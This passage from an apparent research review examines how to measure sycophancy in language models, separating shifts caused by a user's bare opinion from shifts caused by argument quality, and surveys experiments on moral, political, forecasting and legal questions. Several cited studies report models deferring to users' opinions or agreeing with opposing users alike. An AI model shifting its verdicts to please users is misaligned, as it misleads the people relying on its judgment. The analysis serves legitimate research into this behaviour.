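Many companies do not release token probabilities. Even when they do, the first token's probabilities are weak evidence of the verdict if the model reasons at length before answering. The experimenter can instead ask the same question many times and count the answers, but small samples are imprecise. Huang and Zhang point out that 21 identical answers are still compatible with a 13% chance of the opposite answer.

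She can also ask the model to state a probability, but she should not mix stated and calculated probabilities in one comparison. Kumaran (2026) found in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that token probabilities tracked the evidence for an answer and its correctness, whereas stated confidence was more closely related to the model's readiness to commit to the answer.

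Probabilities are also bounded, so statisticians often convert them into *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), which have no upper or lower limit. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0. A rise from 0.50 to 0.55 adds 0.20 to the log-odds, whereas a rise from 0.94 to 0.99 adds 1.84, because the second rise removes most of the remaining doubt. The drawback is that the estimated log-odds are infinite if all 21 sampled answers agree.

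### Splitting the shift into three parts

A model's total shift after a strong argument includes the effect of the user's opinion and the effect of hearing any argument at all. With four conditions, an experimenter can separate these from the quality effect. Call the verdict *b* at baseline, *c* after a bare endorsement of the conclusion (the no-argument control), *w* after a weak argument and *s* after a strong one. Then

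s − b = (c − b) + (w − c) + (s − w)

The first part is the effect of endorsement alone, the second is what a weak argument adds, and the third, the quality effect, is what a strong argument adds beyond a weak one. The numbers below are invented and show a model's probability that the conclusion is true.

| Condition | Probability | Added | Log-odds | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.40 | | −0.41 | |
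| Bare endorsement | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| Weak argument | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Strong argument | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.17 |

The probability rose 24 points from the first condition to the last. Half of the rise came from the user's opinion, a third from the addition of a weak argument, and only a sixth from the argument being a good one. These proportions are nearly the same in log-odds because all four probabilities are near the middle of the scale. An experimenter who ran only the first and last conditions might credit the strong argument with the whole rise.

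The measures differ more in other respects. If the experimenter recorded only the more probable verdict, she would see a flip after the bare endorsement and no further change, so the quality effect would be zero. If the baseline were 0.90 instead of 0.40, the same additions in log-odds would raise the probability to about 0.94, 0.95 and 0.96. The quality effect would shrink from 4 percentage points to 0.7, even though the strong argument's advantage in log-odds would be the same.

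A 4-point effect is also hard to detect by sampling. With 50 answers in each condition, the standard error of the difference between 0.60 and 0.64 is almost 10 points. The difference would be twice its standard error only with about 1,200 answers in each condition. Averaging over many argument pairs reduces the number needed for each pair.

The size of each part depends on how the user phrases the bare endorsement. Huang and Zhang's pushback contained no arguments, so their results in effect measure the first part. On the stories where they tried all three levels of confidence, Claude Haiku 4.5 shifted by 36 points when the user leaned hesitantly towards the opposite verdict, and by 11 when the user was certain of it. Across the stories, a fairly confident opinion moved GPT-5 mini by 38 points, but "I don't think your answer is right" moved it by only 5. The control should therefore state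 the same conclusion as the arguments, with the same confidence. Otherwise, the effect of a difference in tone will be counted in the second part, as if the reasons had caused it.

The first part is not necessarily a mistake either, because someone's opinion can be evidence, especially if that person is often right. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, added claims supporting wrong answers to factual multiple-choice questions. Four recent models adopted those answers more often as the stated past accuracy of the source rose. It made little difference whether the user or only a private grader would see the reply, which counts against the idea that the models were simply trying to please the user. But a user's bare opinion still moved them more than the same claim from a neutral third party. People disagree about whether a stranger's opinion deserves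 much weight on a moral question.

### How far a verdict should move

Probability theory offers a standard for the size of a shift. Let *H* be the claim in question and *E* some new evidence. Bayes' theorem, written in log-odds, is

log [P(H|E) / P(not-H|E)] = log [P(H) / P(not-H)] + log [P(E|H) / P(E|not-H)]

The term on the left is the *posterior* log-odds, the belief after the evidence. The first term on the right is the *prior* log-odds, the belief before it. The last is the logarithm of the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the evidence is equally probable either way, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the belief should not change.

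In the invented example, the bare endorsement raised the probability from 0.40 to 0.52, which multiplies the odds by about 1.6. That would be the right response to a user whose yes-or-no opinions on such questions are correct about 62% of the time. The odds after the strong argument were 1.19 times the odds after the weak one. The experimenter can use the standard to judge whether this difference is too large or too small only if she has an independent way to work out the likelihood ratio.

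Kumaran and colleagues could calculate how far Gemma's confidence should move because they told it how accurate its adviser was. If an adviser is right 80% of the time on a two-way question, its advice should multiply the odds of the answer it recommends by 4. Advice that agreed with Gemma's first answer moved its confidence by about the right amount, 1.1 times the Bayesian shift, but opposing advice moved it by 2.6 times the Bayesian shift. Gemma even responded to advice that was right 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. When it could not see its first answer, it usually switched unless its initial confidence was above about 0.77.

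Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, found the opposite error, with models updating too little. They tested models that had not been trained as assistants, taking the priors, likelihoods and posteriors from token probabilities. One item asked how much a speaker's preference for "social observers" should raise the odds that her favourite author is Jane Austen rather than Shakespeare. The models usually moved in the right direction, but on average only about 30% to 48% as far as their own likelihoods implied. The researchers could not explain the shortfall, and they warn that token probabilities may not capture what a model would act on. Together, these studies give no reason to expect all models to err in the same direction.

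### BASIL and moral judgments

No adviser has a known track record on moral questions. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by taking the likelihoods from the model under test. It checks only whether the model's probabilities are consistent with one another, not whether a verdict is correct.

Their moral cases come from Moral Stories, a dataset of short scenarios that each include a social norm, a person's intention and an action. In one example, Anna skips her friend Stacy's wedding because it is too far away. A model first gives the probability that this was moral. The researchers then add that Anna is supporting three children and can't take more days off work, and the model gives the probability again. In separate prompts, it estimates how likely this new fact would be if skipping the wedding were moral, and how likely if it were not. The researchers use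 these estimates and the first probability to calculate what the second probability should have been.

Suppose, to invent some figures, that the model starts at 0.30 and puts the probability of the new fact at 0.6 if the action was moral and 0.2 if it was not. The likelihood ratio is 3, and the posterior should be

(0.6 × 0.30) / (0.6 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.70) = 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 0.56

If the model answers 0.80, it has moved too far by its own estimates.

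To measure sycophancy, Atwell and colleagues asked the model for its posterior in three ways. The first prompt told the model to suppose that the new fact was true. The second said that a named third person believed the action was moral because of the fact, and the third said that the user believed this for the same reason. The difference between the second and third posteriors measures the effect of the opinion being the user's own. Comparisons with the first prompt are harder to interpret, because it tells the model to assume the fact, while in the other two the fact is part of someone's argument and the model may doubt it.

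They tested small and medium-sized models: Llama 3.2 in two sizes, Mistral 7B, Phi-4, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Besides judging the moral cases, the models predicted how conversations would end and judged what is acceptable in different cultures, with about 500 items in each task. The table gives the average changes in log-odds when the models stated a single probability.

| Model | From no opinion to user's opinion | From third person's opinion to user's |
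|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

A change of 1.16 would raise a probability of 0.50 to 0.76, and a change of 0.15 would raise it to 0.54. Every model shifted statistically significantly more when the opinion was the user's than when it was a third person's. For GPT-4o mini, though, most of the shift also occurred with a third person's opinion. These averages cover all three tasks, so the size of the effect on moral judgments alone is unknown.

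The models were also inconsistent when nobody had expressed an opinion. On a scale from 0 to 1, the root mean square difference between their stated posteriors and the calculated ones ranged from 0.20 (GPT-4o mini) to 0.45 (Mistral 7B). The user's opinion increased this error when a model had already moved too far and reduced it when the model had not moved far enough. The increase was inevitable, because the researchers looked only at cases where the opinion pushed the probability up, and raising a number that is already too high makes the error larger. The reduction is a warning that a model can end up nearer the Bayesian answer because it deferred to its user.

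The "evidence" in BASIL consists of new facts about a case, such as Anna's three children, which GPT-5.1 wrote to make the action look more moral. BASIL therefore does not measure a quality effect, which requires comparing arguments about the same facts. Its standard of internal consistency also accepts whatever likelihoods the model supplies. If a model treated Anna's star sign as strong evidence about the morality of skipping a wedding, BASIL would require it to change its verdict accordingly.

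### When a good argument should change nothing

Bayes' theorem doesn't easily account for arguments from known facts. *An Axiomatic Framework for Belief Updates* (2013) defines the likelihood ratio relative to a person's current state of information, and someone who already has a piece of evidence learns nothing by hearing it again. The strong argument about children's photographs relies on the facts that pictures last online and that young children can't consent, both of which appear many times in any current model's training data. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would already have worked out everything that follows from those facts, so no argument from them could change its verdict. A model that keeps its verdict after a good argument may therefore be responding correctly.

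A model may have all the relevant facts without having worked out what they imply together, so an argument can justifiably change its verdict. Bayes' theorem does not determine how far the verdict should move, because it assumes that the reasoner has already worked out those implications. One approach is to treat the fact that the user made the argument as evidence, and to ask how much more likely such an argument would be if its conclusion were true than if it were false. But the model may estimate that ratio poorly. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that, in a forecasting system, asking a model directly for a log-likelihood ratio gave inflated weights that often had the wrong sign.

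Treating the argument as evidence also explains why a weak argument can count against its conclusion. Imagine that a campaign group has spent a year looking for the best case against posting children's photographs, and all it offers is the appeal to tradition. If a good argument existed, the group would probably have found it. Suppose the group would offer only this argument 20% of the time if the conclusion were true and 60% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is one third, so a probability of 0.40 that the conclusion is true should fall to about 0.18. A casual user who offers the same argument has not searched, so her failure to find a better one is only weak evidence against the conclusion.

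A model could therefore show a quality effect because it draws conclusions about the speaker. To test for this, an experimenter can tell the model that the argument was picked at random from a list of good and bad ones. The choice then carries no information about whether a better argument exists. If the weak argument lowers the verdict only when the model isn't told this, the model was probably reacting to the speaker's failure to give a better argument.

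A quality effect of zero is just as ambiguous. The model may be insensitive to the quality of arguments, or its prior may be so firm that no argument could have moved it. If the model moves after a bare opinion in the no-argument control, the second explanation is ruled out. If it doesn't move, the experimenter needs another control that introduces a decisive new fact, such as that the child in the photographs has asked her mother to stop posting them. The table shows how to read four patterns in which strong and weak arguments have the same effect.

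| Bare opinion | Either argument | Decisive new fact | Likeliest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | No shift | No shift | Firm prior, or a verdict at the end of the scale |
| No shift | No shift | Shift | The model had already considered both arguments, or arguments don't affect it |
| Shift | Same shift as opinion | Larger shift | Compliance with the user's opinion |
| Shift | Larger shift than opinion | Still larger shift | Response to being given a reason, good or bad |

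Without such a control, a model that rarely changes its answers can appear to be judging arguments well. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion on factual questions in 21% of cases, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also followed a source described as trustworthy in only 27% of cases, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, although half of the suggestions were correct. The researchers acknowledge that a model with firmer initial answers would show this pattern regardless of who made the suggestion. They also found that instructing a model not to defer to its user made it less willing to follow reliable sources. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for several methods of reducing sycophancy. Models that yielded less to unsupported pressure often also responded less to real evidence.

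Choosing cases on which a model's own answers are split is a more direct way to rule out a firm prior. In Huang and Zhang's experiment, a user's fairly confident opinion did not move Claude Opus 5's verdicts even on such cases, so firm priors probably don't explain its resistance there. The user gave no reasons, so the experiment doesn't show whether a good argument would have moved them.

The second row of the table still has two explanations. To distinguish them, the experimenter can ask the model, in a separate conversation, to list the main reasons for the conclusion. If the list includes the strong argument, the lack of movement is defensible. If the list omits it, and the verdict still does not move on a question where the model's own answers are split, indifference to arguments is the more likely explanation.

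## Experiments that vary argument strength on moral and political questions

An ideal test of the quality effect would give a model a strong and a weak argument for the same moral conclusion, in separate conversations. Independent judges would rate the quality of both arguments beforehand, and the arguments would match in length, tone and confidence. In another conversation, the user would state the conclusion without giving a reason. A search found no published experiment that meets all these conditions. Some researchers have separated substance from wording in legal cases, but their work concerns legal rather than moral conclusions.

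Four experiments come close to varying argument strength directly, and each uses a different proxy for argument quality. *Echoes of Agreement* (Kaur, 2025) took arguments from a collection that already had quality labels. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) varied the capability of the model making the arguments. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared replies that had changed a real person's view with replies that had not. *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) replaced relevant arguments with arguments about something else.

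| Experiment | Same moral conclusion? | Quality rated independently? | Wording matched? | No-argument control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaur | Same claim, sometimes moral | Yes | No | No, only a baseline |
| Nogueira and colleagues | Same side, sometimes moral | No | No | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Replies to the same post, sometimes moral | No, only persuasive success | No | No |
| Cisneros-Velarde | No, strongly moral topics left out | No | Partly, one plain sentence per argument | No, only a baseline |

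A baseline does not count as a no-argument control because nobody expresses an opinion in it.

### Arguments with quality labels

Kaur's main experiment used 62 claims from the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire about political attitudes. Some are moral, such as the claim that punishment should matter more than rehabilitation in criminal justice. GPT-4 wrote arguments for and against each claim, and Kaur checked their quality by hand. Four models (Cohere's Command R, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.2 and Mistral) gave answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which Kaur converted to numbers from −2 to 2 and averaged over ten runs with differently worded prompts. The models received the argument either with the question (the single-turn version) or after giving a first answer (the two-turn version).

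| Model | No argument | Against, one turn | For, one turn | Against, two turns | For, two turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | −0.38 | −1.04 | 0.39 | −1.09 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.39 | −0.53 | 0.35 | −0.53 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 | −0.31 | 0.07 | 0.57 | −0.62 | 0.38 |
| Mistral | −0.28 | −0.58 | 0.79 | −0.54 | 0.46 |

Every model agreed with the claims more after supporting arguments than after opposing ones, by 0.50 to 1.76 points. The two-turn version, which showed the argument later, doubled this difference for Llama 3.2 and reduced it for Mistral.

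Shifts from the baseline matched the direction of the arguments less consistently. DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly below its baseline after supporting arguments, and opposing arguments in a single turn raised Llama 3.2's average by 0.38. When opposing arguments came in the second turn, Llama 3.2's answers moved by an average of 1.44 points in either direction, but their overall average fell by only 0.33. If both figures describe the same answers, nearly two-fifths of the movement was towards the claims that the arguments attacked. If argument quality changed the ratings by only a few tenths of a point, the effect would be hard to detect in answers this variable.

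To study argument strength, Kaur used an IBM collection of 30,497 arguments on 71 debatable propositions, with each argument labelled for quality and for the side it takes. Kaur reports in the abstract that the intensity of sycophancy "correlates with argument strength", but the paper gives no correlation coefficient. Its discussion of the result concerns direction, with models moving up after supporting arguments and down after opposing ones. A chart presents the results by strength, but the text does not state how much further a strong argument moved a model than a weak one. The claim may be right, but the evidence for it is weaker than the abstract suggests. Nogueira and colleagues nevertheless cite the claim as a finding that their own results "confirm and extend".

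Even a clear correlation would have been hard to interpret, because crowd-sourced arguments also vary in length, vocabulary and choice of facts, as the two debate posts about the common good did. The prompts introduced each text neutrally, as an argument for or against the statement, and asked for the "correct opinion", without stating what the user believed. Calling the resulting shift sycophancy assumes that the models treated the argument as the user's own view. They may have, but a model responding only to a persuasive reason would also have shifted.

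*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) used materials closer to those of the 1981 experiment on comprehensive examinations. It repeated earlier studies of people, one of which had paired strong or weak arguments for a policy with strong or weak arguments against it. The policies were drilling and the DREAM Act, a proposed American immigration law. The models' ratings of the arguments often did not match the intended strengths. On drilling, the ratings of o3-mini and Mistral 4 Small partly matched them, and on the DREAM Act only those of Gemini 2.0 Flash did. If a model's opinion moved equally far after the strong and weak arguments, the model might not have responded to their quality, or might have ranked them differently from the people who labeled them.

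The earlier paper *How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* (2023) varied the reasoning directly. A helper model rewrote a persuader's messages to include fallacies, such as false dilemmas and appeals to popular opinion. In a comparison condition, another helper made the messages convincing, fair and valid. The persuader argued for the same side in both conditions, as the ideal test requires. But the permitted fallacies included false information, so a fallacious message could introduce new false claims as well as bad reasoning. The two versions would also differ in wording because they were rewritten separately.

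### Stronger and weaker persuaders

Researchers can get many arguments more easily by having one model argue with another. In an early example, *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models*, Huang, Pi and Mougan (2024) had eight models try to talk one another out of their choices in 100 ambiguous moral scenarios. The models differed far more in how readily they changed their choices than in how well they persuaded others, but the researchers did not vary the quality of the arguments.

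Nogueira and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese. Claude Opus 4.6 also played the user, improvising five messages in each conversation. Depending on the conversation, the user agreed with a claim, disagreed with it or was undecided. A separate model, Qwen3.5-397B, then read each conversation and judged whether the tested model's last reply agreed with the claim, disagreed, stayed neutral or refused to engage.

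The researchers called a model sycophantic on a topic if it ended up agreeing with both the user who supported the claim and the user who opposed it. The median model was sycophantic on 50% of topics when users asked directly for its opinion, and on 78.9% when they debated the topic without asking for an opinion. The paper describes the increase as two- to threefold, although the medians imply a factor of about 1.6. The change varied greatly between models. Llama 4 Maverick rose from 34.2% to 94.7% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 5.3% to 7.9%, while Kimi K2 fell from 31.6% to 23.7%.

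Users with an opinion argued for it in the direct conversations too, as well as asking what the model thought, so these figures don't compare arguments with no arguments. The standard for agreement also differed. In a debate, where the model never had to state its opinion, the judge looked at whether it conceded the user's points or pushed back. In one debate about abortion, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 told the user that the argument was strong and that it would stop playing devil's advocate, and the judge counted this as agreeing that Brazil should decriminalize abortion. Someone can find an argument strong without accepting its conclusion, so some of these concessions may not be verdicts.

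The 78.9% figure alone is not enough to distinguish compliance from a response to good arguments, because the same capable model wrote the arguments for both sides. A model that agrees with both users on euthanasia might have heard good arguments from both. Each simulated user presented one side for five messages, and a fair-minded listener could well be swayed by each. There is other evidence that models agree indiscriminately. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026), nudges towards a benchmark's moral answer worked hardly better than nudges away from it.

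Nogueira and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with three persuaders of decreasing capability: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sabiazinho-4, a small Brazilian model. They first found 55 combinations of a target model and a topic where the target had stayed neutral in a debate with an undecided user. Each persuader argued both sides of all 55, in 110 conversations. The researchers then took 200 combinations where the target had favoured one side, and each persuader argued the opposite side. A few of these conversations have no recorded result. The table shows how often the target ended on the persuader's side.

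| Persuader | Target began neutral | Target held the opposite position |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92 of 110 (83.6%) | 142 of 200 (71.0%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89 of 110 (80.9%) | 118 of 199 (59.3%) |
| Sabiazinho-4 | 85 of 110 (77.3%) | 116 of 198 (58.6%) |

The strongest persuader beat the weakest by 6.3 percentage points with neutral targets and by 12.4 points with committed ones. Nogueira and colleagues conclude from this that argument quality matters only when the target already holds a position. They think almost any sustained argument will sway a model with no position, but changing an existing position takes good arguments, and more capable models produce better ones.

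Argument quality plausibly matters more when the target model is committed to a position, because a committed target is likely to raise objections that the persuader has to answer over the remaining messages. An undecided target gives the persuader less to answer, so a mediocre case may be enough. If this is right, experiments that use only undecided models will underestimate how much argument quality matters.

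### Whether the gaps exceed sampling error

With 110 conversations per persuader, a gap of 6 points could easily be due to chance. The standard error of the difference between two proportions, *p* and *q*, from *n* and *m* conversations is

√[p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/m]

For the neutral targets this gives

√[0.836 × 0.164/110 + 0.773 × 0.227/110] ≈ 0.053

or 5.3 percentage points. The same calculation for committed targets gives 4.7 points. To test whether capability matters more with committed targets, one has to compare the two gaps with each other. The standard error of that comparison combines the other two: √(5.3² + 4.7²) ≈ 7.1.

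| Quantity | Estimate (points) | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap with neutral targets | 6.4 | 5.3 | −4 to 17 |
| Gap with committed targets | 12.4 | 4.7 | 3 to 22 |
| Difference between the gaps | 6 | 7.1 | −8 to 20 |

(The paper gives the first gap as 6.3 because it subtracts rounded percentages.) Only the gap with committed targets exceeds sampling error. Claude Opus 4.6 was very probably better than Sabiazinho-4 at moving committed targets from their positions. With neutral targets, capability may have made no difference, or as much difference as it did with committed ones. The data are therefore compatible with the claim that quality matters only against an existing position, but they give little reason to prefer it to the simpler claim that stronger persuaders do somewhat better with any target.

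This calculation treats the conversations as independent, although all three persuaders faced the same cases. A paired analysis could be more precise, but it requires knowing how often one persuader succeeded where the other failed, which the paper does not report. Its repeat runs allow a rough estimate. When Nogueira and colleagues ran 148 conversations twice with the same persuader, the judge's verdicts differed in 31 of them, or 21%. If verdicts differed no more often than that between two different persuaders, the standard errors would fall to about 4.3 and 3.1 points. The gap with neutral targets would still be only 1.5 standard errors from zero, and the difference between the gaps only 1.1. However, the cases come from just 13 models and 38 topics, and results for the same model or topic are probably similar, which would make the true uncertainty larger.

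The apparent doubling of the gap also depends on the scale. Even the weakest persuader convinced 77% of neutral targets, so the strongest had little room to do better. In log-odds, the gap is 0.41 with neutral targets and 0.55 with committed ones, an increase of about a third.

The three persuaders' results didn't rise steadily with capability either. Against committed targets, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sabiazinho-4 were less than a point apart, and only Opus did clearly better. Its advantage was greatest with targets that yielded easily. Mistral Large 3 abandoned its position in 94% of conversations with Opus and 61% of those with Haiku. Three resistant targets (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2) abandoned their positions in only 6% to 27% of conversations, whichever model was arguing.

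Nobody rated the arguments, so the cause of Opus's advantage is unknown. The simulated users could cite facts, data and international comparisons, and a capable model may choose these more skilfully or invent them more convincingly. It can also adapt better to what the target has just written. It might defend a more moderate version of its side. That would help even if its arguments were no better, since *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found that models adopt moral views less readily when those views are far from their own.

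In some conversations, the persuader's arguments can't have been sound. Six of the 38 topics concern settled science, such as whether vaccines are safe and whether the Earth is round. The persuader always took the side opposite to the target's, so a target that correctly held that vaccines are safe would have faced a persuader arguing that they are not. A persuader's greater success in such a conversation can't come from better evidence for a true conclusion. Another 11 topics concern Brazil's economy, and several of the political topics ask for judgments about two of the country's presidents. Abortion, euthanasia, the death penalty, veganism and animal testing are among the few plainly moral topics, and Nogueira and colleagues do not report the persuaders' results for these separately.

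### Replies that changed a person's view

Chen and colleagues measured argument strength in a way that does not depend on a model's capability. On Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, people post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to challenge it. A poster whose view changes answers the successful reply with a delta symbol (Δ). The researchers took 2,262 posts and paired each reply that had directly earned a delta with a randomly chosen unsuccessful reply to the same post, which gave 3,016 pairs.

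Eight models then played the role of the original poster, read each reply separately, and answered yes or no to whether it had changed "their" view. Chen and colleagues compared these answers with the deltas using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5.

In this design, kappa can be read as a kind of quality effect, with success in persuading the poster as the stand-in for quality. Let *m* be the proportion of all judgments in which a model missed a real change of view, and *f* the proportion in which it reported a change that hadn't happened. Half of the replies had succeeded, so the model reported a change after a proportion 1 − 2*m* of the successful replies and 2*f* of the failed ones. The difference is

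(1 − 2m) − 2f = 1 − 2(m + f)

which is also the formula for kappa when half of the replies are successes. GPT-5.5 therefore reported a change about 18 percentage points more often after a successful reply than after a failed one, and GPT-4o mini about 8 points more often. With 3,016 replies of each kind, the sampling error is only about 1.3 points, so even the smaller difference is unlikely to be chance.

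The published error rates of three models show how much else varied.

| Model | Change reported after successful replies | After failed replies | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 75% | 9 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 57% | 44% | 13 |
| GLM-4.7 | 38% | 27% | 11 |

Gemini reported a change after most replies and GLM after fewer than half, but they distinguished the two kinds of reply about equally well. A researcher who measured only how often each model reported a change would have concluded that they judged arguments very differently.

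All eight models also reported fewer changes when Chen and colleagues asked them to predict, as outside observers, whether the poster's view would change. Gemini's rates fell from 84% to 24% for successful replies and from 75% to 17% for failed ones. Rewording the task lowered its rates by about 60 percentage points, roughly seven times the difference between successful and failed replies.

Low agreement with the deltas doesn't show that the models judged arguments badly. Each delta records one person's reaction, and that person may have been persuaded by a point that would not persuade most readers. A reply that earned no delta might contain an excellent argument that the poster was too stubborn to accept. Chen and colleagues also point out that some posters changed their views only after further exchanges, and that a delta can mark anything from a substantial adjustment to a complete reversal.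 A second group of people judging the same replies would have shown how high a kappa one could reasonably expect.

In some respects the models may have come closer than the posters to judging arguments on their merits. Replies that relied only on emotion persuaded people 42% of the time and the models 24% on average, though such replies made up just 1% of the sample. Confident words such as "certainly" were associated with success among people but not among models. Neither emotion nor confidence makes an argument more cogent. In other respects the models compared less well. Appeals to credibility swayed them more than they swayed people. Replies that used words that were not in the original post were more persuasive to people but less persuasive to models, which might mean that the models undervalued new considerations. Longer replies did better with both, but the published results don't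 show how much of that was due to better reasoning and how much to length.

About 45% of the posts defended value judgments, which included moral views as well as judgments about what is important or worthless. The models' agreement with the deltas was about the same for these posts as for those defending factual claims or policy proposals. This is some evidence that the models are no worse at telling successful arguments from unsuccessful ones on moral questions than on factual ones. However, the models were playing someone who had already written a defence of a view, and they never gave their own verdict before or after reading the reply, so the experiment did not measure whether their verdicts shifted.

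### One-sided arguments and irrelevant ones

Cisneros-Velarde measured changes in models' own answers to 30 controversial questions about history, politics and religion, such as whether the creation of the Federal Reserve was good for the United States. Each question had three to seven one-sentence arguments for one answer, 132 in all. GPT-5 supplied the preliminary list, and Cisneros-Velarde checked that each argument supported the intended answer and contained no false information. Five models answered each question 50 times, with and without the arguments, and Cisneros-Velarde counted the most common response as the model's answer.

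When the arguments appeared in a single block of text before a yes-or-no question, gpt-oss-120b gave the answer they supported on 18 of the 30 questions, up from 4. Llama 3.3 70B went from 3 to 13 and Mistral 7B from 0 to 3. The effect disappeared when the prompt stated a view and asked the models to confirm it with a yes or no, and none of them ever gave the answer that the arguments supported.

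The number of arguments had no consistent effect. Questions with three arguments could produce a change, and so could questions with seven. Each question had a fixed number of arguments, so any effect of the number is hard to separate from differences between the questions. With that limitation, the models may not have been simply counting reasons, as uninvolved listeners may do.

Next, Cisneros-Velarde replaced the arguments for each question with arguments from another question. For Llama 3.3 70B, the number of answers on the intended side fell from 13 to 2, slightly below the model's baseline. Cisneros-Velarde concludes that the content of the arguments caused the original shift, and that sycophancy cannot consistently explain it.

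The first conclusion is reasonable. Relevance is part of cogency, and an argument about the French Revolution does not support a view about the Federal Reserve. In that sense the drop is a quality effect, and it shows that the model did not move towards an answer merely because a list of arguments came before the question. But the comparison is as coarse as the one with the absurd advice about sentient laptops, because a model can produce the drop just by detecting that an argument is off the subject.

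The second conclusion doesn't follow, because the replacement removed evidence of the user's opinion along with the reasons. A model can infer what the user probably thinks of the Federal Reserve from a list of complaints about it, but not from a list of complaints about the French Revolution. A purely sycophantic model would therefore also move less after the replacement. To separate the explanations, an experimenter could have the user state the same opinion about the Federal Reserve alongside both lists. If the relevant arguments still moved the model further, guessing the user's opinion could no longer explain the difference.

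*MillStone* (2025) also found that a single one-sided argument could shift a model's stance by more than 50% on at least one issue for eight of the nine models tested. Some shifts went in the opposite direction to the arguments. For example, one-sided arguments against a ban on TikTok moved Llama 3.1 8B 12.2% towards favouring the ban. A model might reasonably respond like this if it took poor arguments as a sign that no better ones existed, but random variation is at least as likely. Such reversals were more common with Claude Opus 4 because it had refused to take a stance before seeing any arguments, so there was no real position to measure a shift from.

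Cisneros-Velarde left out strongly moral topics on the grounds that factual arguments about them are hard to find. But a moral argument doesn't need to rely on disputed or unfamiliar facts. Both arguments about children's photographs, for example, start from facts that almost everyone accepts. A more serious problem is that some moral claims, such as that it is good to harm someone without reason, have hardly any arguments in their favour. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing questions on which thoughtful people disagree.

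## Substance and wording in experiments on legal argument

Appeal courts regularly decide questions on which experts disagree. When one of three judges dissents, the judges have studied the same facts and law and published opposite conclusions. Such a case has no uncontroversial answer against which to check a model's decision, so it is a useful comparison for a moral question. Lawyers also hold that a judge should hear both parties and be open to persuasion by either, but that her ruling should not depend on which party hired the better advocate.

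Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, collected 500 split decisions from the US federal Courts of Appeals. OpenAI's o1 reduced each case to three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and changed the names so that models would not recognise the case. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 agreed with the real court only 46% to 54% of the time. When asked the same question 20 times, GPT-4o gave both possible answers on 43% of the cases. A legal expert compared some of these contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis. The models had weighed the arguments or interests differently between runs.

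### Two advocates and one judge

In *Persuadability and LLMs as Legal Decision Tools*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) used cases of this kind to measure how much an advocate's skill affects a model's ruling. They took five split decisions from the American collection, five from the England and Wales Court of Appeal and five from the Irish Supreme Court. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. Each wrote several arguments of at most 300 words for both sides of every case, under instructions to be honest and faithful to the facts. Preliminary tests had suggested that the four models differed in persuasiveness, so Suttle and Lillis used the advocate's identity as a proxy for argument quality, as Nogueira and colleagues did in their experiment.

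In each trial, a judge model read the facts, the central legal question and one argument for each party, written by different advocates. It then decided the case as a court in that country should. The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random and ran 1,200 trials with each of 20 judges, some of which were the same model with more or less reasoning. For two advocates who met in *n* trials and won *m*₁ and *m*₂ of them, the judge's *pairwise persuadability* is

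p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

If GPT-5.1 beats GPT-4o in 80 trials out of 100, the difference in wins is 60 and the score is 60/200 = 0.30. This means GPT-5.1 won 30 percentage points more often than the 50% expected if advocates made no difference. *Population persuadability* is the sum of the differences in wins across all six pairs of advocates, divided by twice the total number of trials.

The pairwise score is closely related to the quality effect. Suppose a party wins 70% of the time when it has the stronger advocate and 30% when its opponent does. The stronger advocate wins 70% of trials, so the score is 0.20. Swapping the advocates changes the party's chance of winning by 40 percentage points, twice the score, because it improves one side's argument and worsens the other's.

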